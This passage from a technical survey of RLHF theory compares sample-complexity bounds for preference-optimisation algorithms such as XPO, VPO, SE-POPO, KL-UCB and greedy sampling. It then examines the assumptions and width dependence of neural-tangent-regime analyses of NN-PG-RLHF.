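| $Z$ cancels from reward differences | The DPO loss | Yes |
| The DPO loss is convex in the parameters | Finding the minimiser, as Kim and colleagues assume | Generally no; it is convex in the log-ratios but not in the weights |
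| Each answer has its own score | Rates for softmax policy gradient; the samplers of Shi and colleagues | No; changing a weight usually changes many answers at once |
| The gradient is at least the best action's probability times the value gap | The $1/t$ rate for softmax policy gradient | Not in general; the score derivatives can cancel or vanish |
| Features are fixed | The bounds of Nika and colleagues, Du and colleagues and Li and colleagues | Only approximately, and only if the weights stay near their initial values |
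| The class contains $\pi^*$ | Convergence to $\pi^*$ whichever pairs people compare | Not automatically; it becomes an assumption about the architecture |

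## Proofs that assume the best-fitting network can be found

The results for log-linear policies depend on fixed features, but a network learns its own. A proof can cover networks by leaving out the weights and working with a class $\Pi$ of policies, which may be every function that a given architecture can represent. It assumes an optimisation oracle that returns the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest training loss. This leaves the statistical question of how many comparisons the algorithm needs if training always succeeds.

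### How on-policy sampling can get stuck

Even with an oracle, online RLHF can miss good answers. An example is the earlier two-answer problem, with rewards of 1 and 0, but now with $\beta = 0.05$ and a reference policy that gives the better answer with probability $e^{-10}$, about once in 22,000 draws. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives it 99.995% of the time and scores 0.5, while the reference policy scores almost zero. On-policy DPO draws both answers from the current policy, so nearly every pair consists of two copies of the worse answer. The DPO loss on such a pair is $\log 2$ for every policy, so the reference policy remains a minimiser of the loss. The better answer takes about 11,000 rounds to appear.

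Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. For any $\beta$ below about 0.18, there is a two-answer problem where, with constant probability, every policy from online DPO's first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls at least $\tfrac18$ short of the best regularised value. The number of rounds is about six at $\beta = 0.05$, 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta = 0.005$.

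### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round the algorithm draws a prompt $x_i$, one answer $y_i$ from the current policy and one answer $\tilde y_i$ from the reference policy, and a labeller compares the two. The next policy is the minimiser over $\Pi$ of

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i) + \ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi),$$

where $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss on all the comparisons so far. The first term, weighted by a small $\alpha > 0$, favours policies that give the reference policy's answers *less* often. After $T$ rounds the algorithm returns the best policy it has produced, which validation data can identify.

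Suppose the first pair in the example is two copies of the common answer. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so the exploration term alone determines the minimiser. If $\Pi$ contains the policies whose implied reward differences lie between $-1$ and 1, the minimiser is the one that gives the rare answer most often, which in this case is $\pi^*$. The second round therefore almost certainly compares the rare answer with the common one. If the rare answer were worse, labellers would reject it 73% of the time, and the DPO loss would soon outweigh the exploration term.

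This is a form of optimism, a standard exploration principle in reinforcement learning: act on the most favourable view of the world that the data still allow. The connection runs through the closed form. If $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $r$, the highest attainable score on a prompt is

$$\beta\log Z = r(\tilde y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y)}.$$

For a given reward on the reference answers, a lower $\log\pi(\tilde y)$ means a higher attainable score. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore picks one that implies a high attainable score. Either that score is accurate and the policy is good, or labellers prefer its answers less often than the score predicts and their comparisons correct the estimate.

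Drawing the second answer from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ matters because, according to Xie and colleagues, drawing both answers from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy covers the good answers well. Another fixed policy would also work, as would a uniform mixture of the policies so far.

### Coverability and the theorem

The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The first is realisability: $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$. The second is that $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})| \le V_{\max}/\beta$ for every policy in the class and every answer. The third is that the class has a moderate coverability, which for a single prompt is

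$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_\mu\,\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\sup_y\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all distributions on answers. The best $\mu$ gives each answer a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in the class gives it. Coverability is therefore the sum of those highest probabilities. It is 1 for a class with a single policy and at most 2 when there are two possible answers. If for every answer some policy gives it with certainty, coverability equals the number of answers.

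The algorithm requires neither $\mu$ nor samples from it. In the example, the reference policy covers $\pi^*$ only up to a factor of 22,000, but the coverability is at most 2. In general, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is one possible choice of $\mu$. For a class of language models, it may not be much smaller than this bound, since a network that could learn to give almost any chosen answer with near certainty would come close to the worst case.

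Let $R_{\max}$ be the range of the true reward. Xie and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the returned policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}} .$$

The regularised value under the true reward converges to the best possible value. For a fixed reward range, reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes about $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The bound has no explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so shrinking $\beta$ as $T$ grows gives a bound on the ordinary value gap.

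The result covers any task in which the current state and action fully determine the next state. This includes writing an answer token by token, since each token is appended to the text, but not conversing with a user whose replies vary.

### Why optimism works

The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy $\pi$. Write $\hat r_\pi = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the reward that the policy implies. Then

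$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi - \log\pi^*\big]}_{\text{too little optimism}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r_\pi - r^*\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r_\pi - r^*\big]}_{\text{error in the implied reward}} .$$

The second part is the amount by which the policy overrates its own answers relative to the reference answers. In the example, the policy on which DPO gets stuck fits its data perfectly and has no such error, so its entire gap of 0.5 comes from the first part.

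XPO's exploration term keeps the first part small, so a poor policy must have a large second part. The algorithm collects the pairs needed to detect this error, each with one answer from the policy and one from the reference. But the policy was fitted to pairs from *earlier* policies, and a good fit to those may not extend to its own answers. The fit fails to extend only when the new policy often gives answers that earlier policies rarely gave. This cannot happen in many rounds, because the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each answer, summed over all answers, is just $C_{\text{cov}}$. The average gap over $T$ rounds therefore shrinks at the rate in the theorem, and the best policy is at least as good as the average one.

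### Two related algorithms

Xiong and colleagues explore with a second policy, the "enhancer". The main policy maximises the objective under the current reward estimate, and the enhancer supplies the other answer, chosen to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. For linear rewards with $d$ features, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) summarises the guarantee as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for a regularised gap of $\varepsilon$, omitting a further factor that comes from using comparisons instead of numerical rewards. With 100 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a million comparisons before the omitted factor. Finding the enhancer is itself a hard optimisation problem. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen and colleagues (2025) object that experiments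 with such methods often replace the algorithm in the theorem with heuristics.

Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), from Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, puts the optimism into the reward model. It minimises

$$\ell(r) - \alpha J^*(r;\pi_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $J^*(r;\pi_{\text{cal}})$ is the best regularised score attainable under $r$, minus the expected reward of a fixed calibration policy. Without that subtraction, the algorithm could add 5 to every reward and look more optimistic without changing the fit. As Chen, Chi and colleagues show, the closed form turns $J^*$ into $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}]$. With $\pi_{\text{cal}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the objective then has the same form as XPO's.

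The guarantees still differ. VPO draws both answers from the current policy, and its regret bound for linear rewards grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove lower bounds showing that the sampling schemes of existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently, so loose analysis does not fully explain the exponential growth. They calibrate against the current policy instead and draw the two answers from consecutive policies. This refinement, mentioned earlier, avoids that growth, but the theorem covers only a fixed list of answers with no prompts.

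### Large differences in reward

XPO's bound contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$, so the number of comparisons grows as $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Xie and colleagues describe exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Mingyu Chen and colleagues show that an algorithm can avoid this dependence by choosing better opponents.

Suppose two answers are worth 9 and 10, and labellers compare each with a reference answer worth 0. The first wins 99.988% of the time and the second 99.995%, so detecting the difference would take a very large number of comparisons. If each is instead compared with an answer worth 9, the win rates are 50% and 73%. XPO always draws one answer in each pair from the reference policy, so its comparisons become less informative as the current policy improves.

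The algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about $R_{\max}$ stages. Each stage has a fixed opponent, and the exploration bonus favors a high predicted win rate against that opponent instead of a high predicted reward. The policy from one stage becomes the opponent in the next. Even with a weak opponent, the algorithm can find a policy whose reward is higher by a constant amount, so the opponents improve from stage to stage. Once the opponent's reward is within about 1 of the rewards of the answers being compared, the shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the shortfall in win rate.

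The value gap, measured in true reward without a penalty, is at most $\varepsilon$ after about $dR_{\max}^7\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $\mathcal R$ is the class of reward functions. For a reward range of 10, $R_{\max}^7$ is ten million, while $e^{4R_{\max}}$ is about $2\times10^{17}$. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in $d$ fixed features, which is hard to reconcile with a logistic function of the reward difference. Mingyu Chen and colleagues report an extension to general function classes that replaces $d$ with another complexity measure. The penalty weight $\beta$ must also shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, and the best policy must stay within a bounded KL divergence of the reference policy.

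### Faster rates under a KL penalty

For a fixed $\beta$, the regularised gap can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, because near the optimum it depends on the square of the reward error. In the original two-answer problem with $\beta = 1$, misjudging the reward difference by 0.1 lowers the objective by only 0.001. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier proofs discarded the KL terms and bounded the gap by the reward error itself. They keep those terms and bound the gap by $1/\beta$ times the expected squared error of an optimistic reward estimate. Squared errors shrink like $1/t$, so their sum over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

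Their algorithm, KL-UCB, fits a reward function by least squares and adds a bonus to each answer's estimated reward. The bonus is larger when the functions still consistent with the data differ more on that answer. The algorithm then samples from the closed-form policy for the reward plus the bonus. Its regret is of order $d_{\mathcal R}\log(N_{\mathcal R}T)/\beta$, where $N_{\mathcal R}$ is the number of functions in the class and $d_{\mathcal R}$ is its eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of answers in which no answer's reward can be predicted from the rewards of those before it. The theorem is for numerical rewards, though Zhao and colleagues expect known techniques to extend it to comparisons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) had already proved a sample complexity proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ for a two-stage method, but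 only under a strong coverage assumption.

The bonus is unnecessary when the penalty is strong. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study an algorithm that simply samples from the optimal policy for the current estimate and compares the result with a reference answer. They prove regret of order $\log T$, both for the Bradley-Terry model and for general preferences that need not come from any reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate optimum gives each answer a probability within a factor $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's, so sampling reaches every answer that matters, if only occasionally. This argument introduces a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ into the bound for general preferences.

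The eluder dimension $d_{\mathcal R}$ can be enormous for neural networks, so a bound without it is valuable. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves one for greedy sampling with numerical rewards, of order $e^{2/\beta}\log T\,\log(N_{\mathcal R}T)/\beta$, and extends the approach to comparisons. Replacing $d_{\mathcal R}$ with $e^{2/\beta}$ helps at $\beta = 1$, where the exponential is about 7.4, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is about 490 million.

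Two further results require stronger structural assumptions. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves regret of order $d^4(\log T)^2$ for greedy sampling against an opponent that covers all feature directions. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that total regret stays bounded no matter how long the algorithm runs. Its conditions imply that each candidate's regret is either zero or above a fixed threshold, so the theorem does not cover classes where regret can be positive but arbitrarily small.

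The bounds can be compared directly once regret is converted into a number of samples. Here $N$ is the size of the relevant class, and the last column omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Feedback and class | Which gap is at most $\varepsilon$ | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Comparisons; linear rewards | Regularised value | $e^{4r_{\max}+2r_{\max}/\beta}\,\kappa d/\varepsilon^2$ |
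| XPO | Comparisons; any finite class | Regularised value | $(V_{\max}+R_{\max})^2e^{4R_{\max}}\,C_{\text{cov}}\log N/\varepsilon^2$ |
| SE-POPO | Comparisons; linear preference probabilities | Value, no penalty | $dR_{\max}^7\log N/\varepsilon^2$ |
| KL-UCB | Numerical rewards; any finite class | Regularised value | $d_{\mathcal R}\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Greedy, with eluder dimension $d_{\text{E}}$ | General preferences; any finite class | Regularised value against the best opponent | $e^{1/\beta}d_{\text{E}}\log N/\varepsilon$ |
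| Greedy, without eluder dimension | Numerical rewards; any finite class | Regularised value | $e^{2/\beta}\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |

The $1/\varepsilon$ rates hold only while $\beta$ is fixed. Guaranteeing an ordinary value gap of $\varepsilon$ generally requires shrinking $\beta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which makes $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ again. This scaling also makes the greedy bounds exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

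### What class size means for a network

All the bounds for finite classes contain the logarithm of the class size $N$. A network with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the natural logarithm of $N$ is about $7.8\times10^{10}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a rate of $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ requires about $8\times10^{12}$ comparisons, roughly five million times the 1.5 million that the Llama 2 team started with. For XPO with $V_{\max} = R_{\max} = 1$, the other factors in the bound multiply this figure by at least 200.

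These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer samples are enough in practice. Zhao and colleagues point to strong open-source chatbots whose developers used fewer than 100,000 samples for preference training. The theorems hold even for the worst reward function in the class, and counting bit patterns means counting two nearly identical networks as separate hypotheses.

A covering number corrects the second problem. It is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within some distance $\epsilon_c$ of one of them. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* uses it in place of class size, which adds an error that shrinks with $\epsilon_c$. For networks the gain is modest because the bound is still proportional to the number of parameters. If $p$ weights lie in a ball of radius $B$ and the output changes by at most $L$ per unit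 change in the weights, the log covering number is at most $p\log(1+2BL/\epsilon_c)$. When $2BL/\epsilon_c = 1000$, this bound is $6.9p$, compared with $11.1p$ for the log of the number of 16-bit weight settings.

Training fewer parameters helps more. Freezing the main network and training only a small adapter of 10 million added 16-bit weights reduces the log class size to $1.1\times10^8$ and the number of comparisons needed to about $10^{10}$. By the covering-number formula, a linear model with 100 features would need about 70,000 comparisons. Restricting the weights to a small region around their starting values can also reduce capacity. But realisability requires $\pi^*$ to lie in the remaining class, which becomes less plausible with each reduction.

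### Rates for deep reward models

Another approach studies the reward network's fit directly. Guoxi Chen, Xing Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bound the distance between the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^*$ of a nonlinear reward model. With $d$ weights and $n$ comparisons, the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ once $n$ is large enough. An earlier bound for nonlinear rewards included a constant, proportional to the model's curvature, that no amount of data could remove. The distance is weighted by

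$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient, at $\theta^*$, of the reward difference in the $i$-th comparison. Directions in weight space that change the predictions a great deal count for more.

The theorem assumes realisability and smooth rewards. It also requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ to be positive, so the comparisons must provide information about every direction in weight space. This takes at least as many comparisons as weights, since each comparison contributes only one direction. A standard transformer violates this condition because doubling the query weights in an attention layer and halving the key weights leaves every output unchanged, so no dataset can provide information about that direction. The weights must also lie in a ball whose permitted radius shrinks as the curvature bounds and the number of weights grow. The result therefore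 applies better to small, smooth reward models without redundant parameters than to large networks.

Estimating the reward *function* instead of the weights avoids the redundancy problem. In ordinary regression, the best achievable squared error for a function of $D$ variables with $s$ derivatives shrinks like $n^{-2s/(2s+D)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The same exponent applies to comparisons with bounded rewards, because the comparison loss then behaves like a squared error in reward differences, up to a factor that depends on the slope of the logistic function. With $s = 2$ and constants ignored, a squared error of 0.01 takes ten million samples when $D = 10$ and $10^{52}$ when $D = 100$. If the reward depends on the text through only a few smooth features, suitable networks can need far fewer samples, because the number of features replaces $D$ in the exponent. The statistical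 case for deep reward models therefore depends on low-dimensional structure in human preferences, and it again assumes that training finds the best fit.

### What training would have to achieve

XPO's proof requires each new policy to do at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the training objective, but not to minimise it exactly. If training falls short of this by a total of $\Delta$ over all $T$ comparisons, carrying the shortfall through the proof adds about $\beta\Delta/(\alpha T)$ to the bound. With the theorem's choice of $\alpha$, the convergence rate stays the same as long as $\Delta$ is at most about $\log|\Pi|$. For the 7-billion-parameter model with $8\times10^{12}$ comparisons, the average loss would have to exceed that of $\pi^*$ by at most about 0.01.

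No theorem here shows that gradient descent gets that close. Exploration makes the task harder. For log-linear policies the DPO loss is convex, but XPO adds a concave term, and the sum is generally neither convex nor concave. Xie and colleagues note that the objective becomes convex when $\beta$ is large relative to the reward range. They expect it to become harder to minimise as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most, and they leave analysing its landscape to future work.

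With a nonlinear policy, the DPO loss alone can cause gradient descent to converge to a suboptimal policy. For the cosine policy from the 2026 paper by Gaur and colleagues, in the two-answer problem with $\beta = 1$, the point $\theta = \pi$ is a local minimum of the expected DPO loss, just as it was a local maximum of the RLHF objective. The expected loss there is 0.79, compared with 0.58 at the optimum, and collecting more comparisons does not reduce this gap of about 0.2.

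## Proofs for very wide networks that stay near their initial weights

If a network is wide enough, a proof can replace the optimisation oracle with ordinary gradient descent. Each weight in a very wide network has to move only slightly to fit the data, and over such short distances the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. In this setting, which theorists call the neural tangent regime, much of the theory of log-linear policies also applies to networks, with an extra error that shrinks as the network widens.

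### The linear approximation, step by step

The usual starting point is a two-layer network with $m$ neurons,

$$f(x;w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{\ell=1}^m b_\ell\,\max(0,\,w_\ell\cdot x).$$

Each $w_\ell$ is a vector of $d$ trainable weights. The output weights $b_\ell$ are random numbers between $-1$ and 1 that stay fixed during training. A neuron is active on the input $x$ if $w_\ell\cdot x > 0$. The derivative of the output with respect to $w_\ell$ is $b_\ell x/\sqrt m$ if the neuron is active and zero otherwise. Stacking these derivatives gives a feature vector $\psi_w(x)$ with $md$ entries, and the network's output is exactly $\psi_w(x)\cdot w$.

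The weights affect the features $\psi_w(x)$ only by determining which neurons are active. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the features keep their initial value $\psi_0(x)$, and the output $\psi_0(x)\cdot w$ is linear in the weights.

The three-answer example, which a linear reward model could not fit, shows how each weight needs to move less as the network gets wider. The answers have features $-1$, $0$ and $1$ and true rewards 0, 1 and 0. Suppose half the neurons start with weight 1 and half with weight $-1$, and within each half the output weights are 1 and $-1$ in equal numbers. The network then outputs zero for every answer. Outputs of $-1$, $0$ and $-1$ would fit the true rewards perfectly, since only differences matter. Half the neurons are active on each outer answer, and to lower the output there by 1, each of their weights has to move by $2/\sqrt m$, which is 0.2 with 100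 neurons and 0.02 with 10,000. The total distance in weight space is 2 at any width. No weight changes sign, so the linear approximation is exact here.

With inputs in more dimensions some neurons do switch. For inputs of length at most 1, a neuron can switch only if $|w_\ell\cdot x|$ was initially smaller than the distance its weights have moved. If the weights move a total distance $R$, a typical neuron moves only $R/\sqrt m$, so few neurons are close enough to their switching point. Du and colleagues bound the mean squared difference between the network and its linear approximation by

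$$\frac{4\,c_{\text{scale}}R^3}{\underline c\,\sqrt m},$$

where $\underline c$ is the smallest initial length of any $w_\ell$ and $c_{\text{scale}}$ comes from an assumption about the inputs. With $R$ and $c_{\text{scale}}/\underline c$ both equal to 1, the bound is 0.04 for 10,000 neurons and 0.004 for a million.

In the linear approximation, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the reward network's weights, so gradient descent finds a near-optimal fit. A softmax policy whose scores come from a network approximated this way becomes a log-linear policy with $md$ fixed features. For the proof to work, the algorithm must keep the weights near their starting point, usually by projecting them back into a ball of radius $R$ or penalising the distance they have moved.

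### Earlier results with known rewards

Researchers first used this approach for reinforcement learning with rewards that the algorithm observes directly. *Neural Trust Region/Proximal Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (2019) studies variants of PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms that limit how far each update moves the policy. With a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy, the ideal update multiplies the current probabilities by an exponential of the estimated values, a closed form like the one in RLHF. The algorithm fits a wide policy network to that target by stochastic gradient descent. The gap in value between the best policy found in $K$ updates and the optimal policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, up to errors from fitting the networks.

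*Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a similar rate for natural policy gradient. It also proves that ordinary policy gradient converges to a stationary point, and that the stationary points are globally optimal if the networks are expressive enough. The proofs require the policy network and the value network to share an architecture and random initial weights. The two networks then have the same tangent features, so a step in the value network's weights translates directly into a change in the policy's scores.

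Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, extend this method to tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. They project a deep value network back into a ball around its initial weights and prove sublinear regret. Their algorithm computes the policy from the value estimates by the closed-form exponential update instead of representing it as a network. They also assume that the current policy's data cover what the best policy would visit, so they don't prove that the algorithm explores enough.

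### NN-PG-RLHF

Du and colleagues added learned rewards and exploration to this framework in NN-PG-RLHF, the neural version of their PG-RLHF algorithm. It uses three two-layer networks of width $m$, one each for the reward, the value of each action, and the policy. The policy is a softmax of $\alpha f(s,a;w)$. The multiplier $\alpha$ matters because a nearly deterministic policy needs large differences between scores, and weights confined to a small ball can't produce them.

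Each trajectory ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. The $N$ phases run as in PG-RLHF, each with $M_{\text{HF}}$ comparisons against a fixed baseline policy and $T$ policy updates, but the networks change three steps:

- The algorithm fits the reward network by $M_\mu$ steps of stochastic gradient descent, projecting the weights back to within $R$ of their initial values.
- The exploration bonus, $1/(1-\gamma)$, goes to every state and action whose tangent features are still poorly covered.
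- Each policy update fits the value network by $M_\theta$ gradient steps and adds a multiple $\eta$ of its weights to $\alpha w$.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bonus equals the largest expected total reward of a trajectory. An unexplored action therefore looks at least as good as anything known. If $\alpha$ rises by $\eta$ at each update, the policy's weights $w$ are a running average of the value network's weights, so they stay inside the same ball as the policy becomes more deterministic.

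The fixed baseline makes the comparisons easier to analyse. The proof has to show that the reward model is accurate on trajectories the next policy will generate. If the baseline also changed, the feature differences would depend on two changing policies instead of one.

### What the theorem assumes

The true reward has to be a function that an infinitely wide network could represent by moving its weights slightly (Assumption 3.2). Formally,

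$$r(s,a) = h(s,a;\mu^0) + \int \mathbf 1\{\phi\cdot\mu > 0\}\;\phi\cdot\nu(\mu)\,dp(\mu),$$

where $h(\cdot\,;\mu^0)$ is the untrained reward network, $\phi$ is the input vector for $(s,a)$, $p$ is the distribution of initial weights, and no entry of $\nu$ exceeds $R/\sqrt d$. It follows that the true reward is everywhere within $R$ of the untrained network's output. A network of width $m$ can match such a reward with an error of order $R/\sqrt m$.

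Assumption 3.3 limits how many inputs lie close to any neuron's switching point. For every starting pair $(s',a')$, policy, vector $v$ and $x > 0$, it requires

$$\Pr\big(|\phi(s,a)\cdot v|\le x\big) \le c_{\text{scale}}\,\frac{x}{\|v\|},$$

where $(s,a)$ is drawn from the states and actions that the policy visits from that start. Du and colleagues call this a standard regularity condition. As written, however, no task satisfies it when inputs have two or more dimensions. The starting pair itself has probability at least $1-\gamma$. If $v$ is perpendicular to that pair's input vector, the left side is at least $1-\gamma$ however small $x$ is, while the right side goes to zero. The flaw looks repairable, because initial weights spread over all directions already make it unlikely that many neurons sit near their switching point on a given input. But the repair would have to go through the proof.

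The condition on the baseline policy (Assumption 3.4) requires that, in every direction of feature space, the difference between any policy's features and the baseline's, each summed over a whole trajectory, have a mean square at least $c_{\text{base}}$ times that of the baseline's own features. The usual language-model setting, in which each answer counts as a single step, does not meet this condition. A wide network can represent a constant function of the answers, and a constant cancels in every comparison, so the difference has zero mean square in that direction. Trajectories of random length can avoid the problem because the constant is added more times in a longer trajectory.

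Assumption 5.1 bounds the transfer error, as for PG-RLHF, but with a linear fit on the tangent features whose weights must lie in the ball. The best such fit must have a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ in the states that the best policy visits, with actions chosen uniformly at random.

### The seven terms of the bound

Theorem 5.2 bounds the value gap, with no KL penalty. With high probability, the gap is at most the sum of the terms below, up to logarithmic factors. All terms but the last are also multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

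Here $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ bounds the length of a trajectory, and $\tau$ is the threshold for counting features as poorly covered. $W = \bar c\sqrt m + R$ bounds both the length of the whole weight vector and the size of the network's output, where $\bar c$ is the largest initial length of any $w_\ell$. The last column shows how each term changes with width when everything else is fixed.

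| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it | Effect of more width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\sqrt{A\,\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ | Transfer to the best policy's states | Better features | Not stated |
| $W/\sqrt T$ | Policy optimisation | More policy updates | Grows as $m^{1/2}$ |
| $\sqrt{\tau N R W}\,/\,M_\theta^{1/4}$ | Fitting the value network | More samples per policy | Grows as $m^{1/4}$ |
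| $\sqrt{md\,\tau N W}\,/\,\big(c_{\text{base}}^{1/4}\,c_{\text{MLE}}^{1/2}\,M_{\text{HF}}^{1/4}\big)$ | Too few comparisons | More comparisons | Grows exponentially in $\sqrt m$ |
| $(md\,HR)^{1/4}\sqrt{\tau N W}\,/\,\big(c_{\text{base}}^{1/4}\,c_{\text{MLE}}^{1/4}\,M_\mu^{1/8}\big)$ | Stopping reward training early | More gradient steps | Grows exponentially in $\sqrt m$ |
| $md/(N\tau)$ | Incomplete exploration | More phases | Grows as $m$ |
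| $B(m^{-1/16})$ | The linear approximation | More width | Shrinks as $m^{-1/16}$ |

At a fixed width, more data and computation shrink the middle five terms toward zero, but the first and last terms remain and form the approximation floor. The first term is hard to keep small when there are many actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it exceeds the largest possible value gap unless $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is below $0.000005$.

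### How wide, and how many comparisons

The last term falls very slowly as the width $m$ grows. Doubling the width reduces $m^{-1/16}$ by about 4%. Halving this factor takes 65,536 times as many neurons, and reducing it tenfold takes $10^{16}$ times as many. A layer needs $10^{16}$ neurons for $m^{-1/16}$ to equal 0.1, which is ten thousand times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

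The small exponent comes from taking two square roots. The root-mean-square error of the linear approximation is of order $m^{-1/4}$. If the loss is off by that much, the fitted weights can be off by the square root of that amount. Converting a reward error into a policy error requires taking another square root, which gives $m^{-1/16}$. The same two steps would turn the usual $M_\mu^{-1/2}$ error of stochastic gradient descent into the $M_\mu^{-1/8}$ in the table.

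Meanwhile, the width makes comparisons less informative in the bound. The constant

$$c_{\text{MLE}} = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-2HW} + e^{2HW}}$$

is the slope of the logistic function at the largest difference in total reward that the reward network might predict. The number of comparisons needed to hold the fourth term steady is proportional to $1/c_{\text{MLE}}^2$, or about $e^{4HW}$. Since $W$ grows like $\sqrt m$, the requirement is exponential in the square root of the width. With $H = \bar c = R = 1$, a network of 100 neurons has $W = 11$, and the factor is about $10^{19}$. At $m = 10^{16}$ it is a number with about 170 million digits. Both the exponent $-1/16$ and this constant appear in the version of the theorem published at ICML 2024.

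The exponential dependence on width is probably an artefact of the proof. Du and colleagues bound the network's output by the length of its weight vector, which grows like $\sqrt m$. But the initial output is a sum of $m$ terms with random signs, divided by $\sqrt m$, so its typical size does not grow with width. Moving the weights a distance $R$ changes the output by at most $R$. If the initial weights came in cancelling pairs, so that the untrained network's output was zero, $R$ could replace $W$ in the formula for $c_{\text{MLE}}$. The factor would then be exponential in the trajectory length but not in the width.

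Even with that repair, the number of samples required would be impractical. Bringing the exploration term down to $\varepsilon$ requires $N\tau$ of order $md/\varepsilon$. Substituting this into the third term gives on the order of $m^3d^2/\varepsilon^6$ samples to evaluate each policy, which is at least $10^{48}$ samples when $m = 10^{16}$. A network this wide also has many directions in weight space that leave the policy unchanged, which conflicts with the Fisher non-degeneracy condition in some other proofs.

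The theorem shows that a version of the full loop, with a learned neural reward, a neural policy and active exploration, would approach the best achievable value if its assumptions held and width and data grew without limit. It gives no usable estimate for a network of practical size. Du and colleagues tested only the linear algorithm, on a task with 22 states.

### Where the $\varepsilon^{-18}$ rate comes from

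Gaur and colleagues (2024) attribute a sample complexity of $\varepsilon^{-18}$ to Du and colleagues' work and describe its rewards as linear. Both descriptions fit PG-RLHF but not NN-PG-RLHF, whose reward model is a neural network. The confusion is understandable, since Du and colleagues presented only the linear theorem in their conference slides.

The rate follows from the parameter choices for PG-RLHF. Reaching a value gap of $\varepsilon$, apart from the transfer error, takes about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ phases. Each phase uses

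- about $\varepsilon^{-12}$ samples to estimate which features the policies have covered;
- about $\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples to evaluate policies, from $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates with $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples each;
- about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ human comparisons.

The coverage estimate accounts for most of the samples, which total $\varepsilon^{-18}$. Of these, $\varepsilon^{-12}$ are human comparisons. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, that is $10^{12}$ comparisons out of $10^{18}$ samples.

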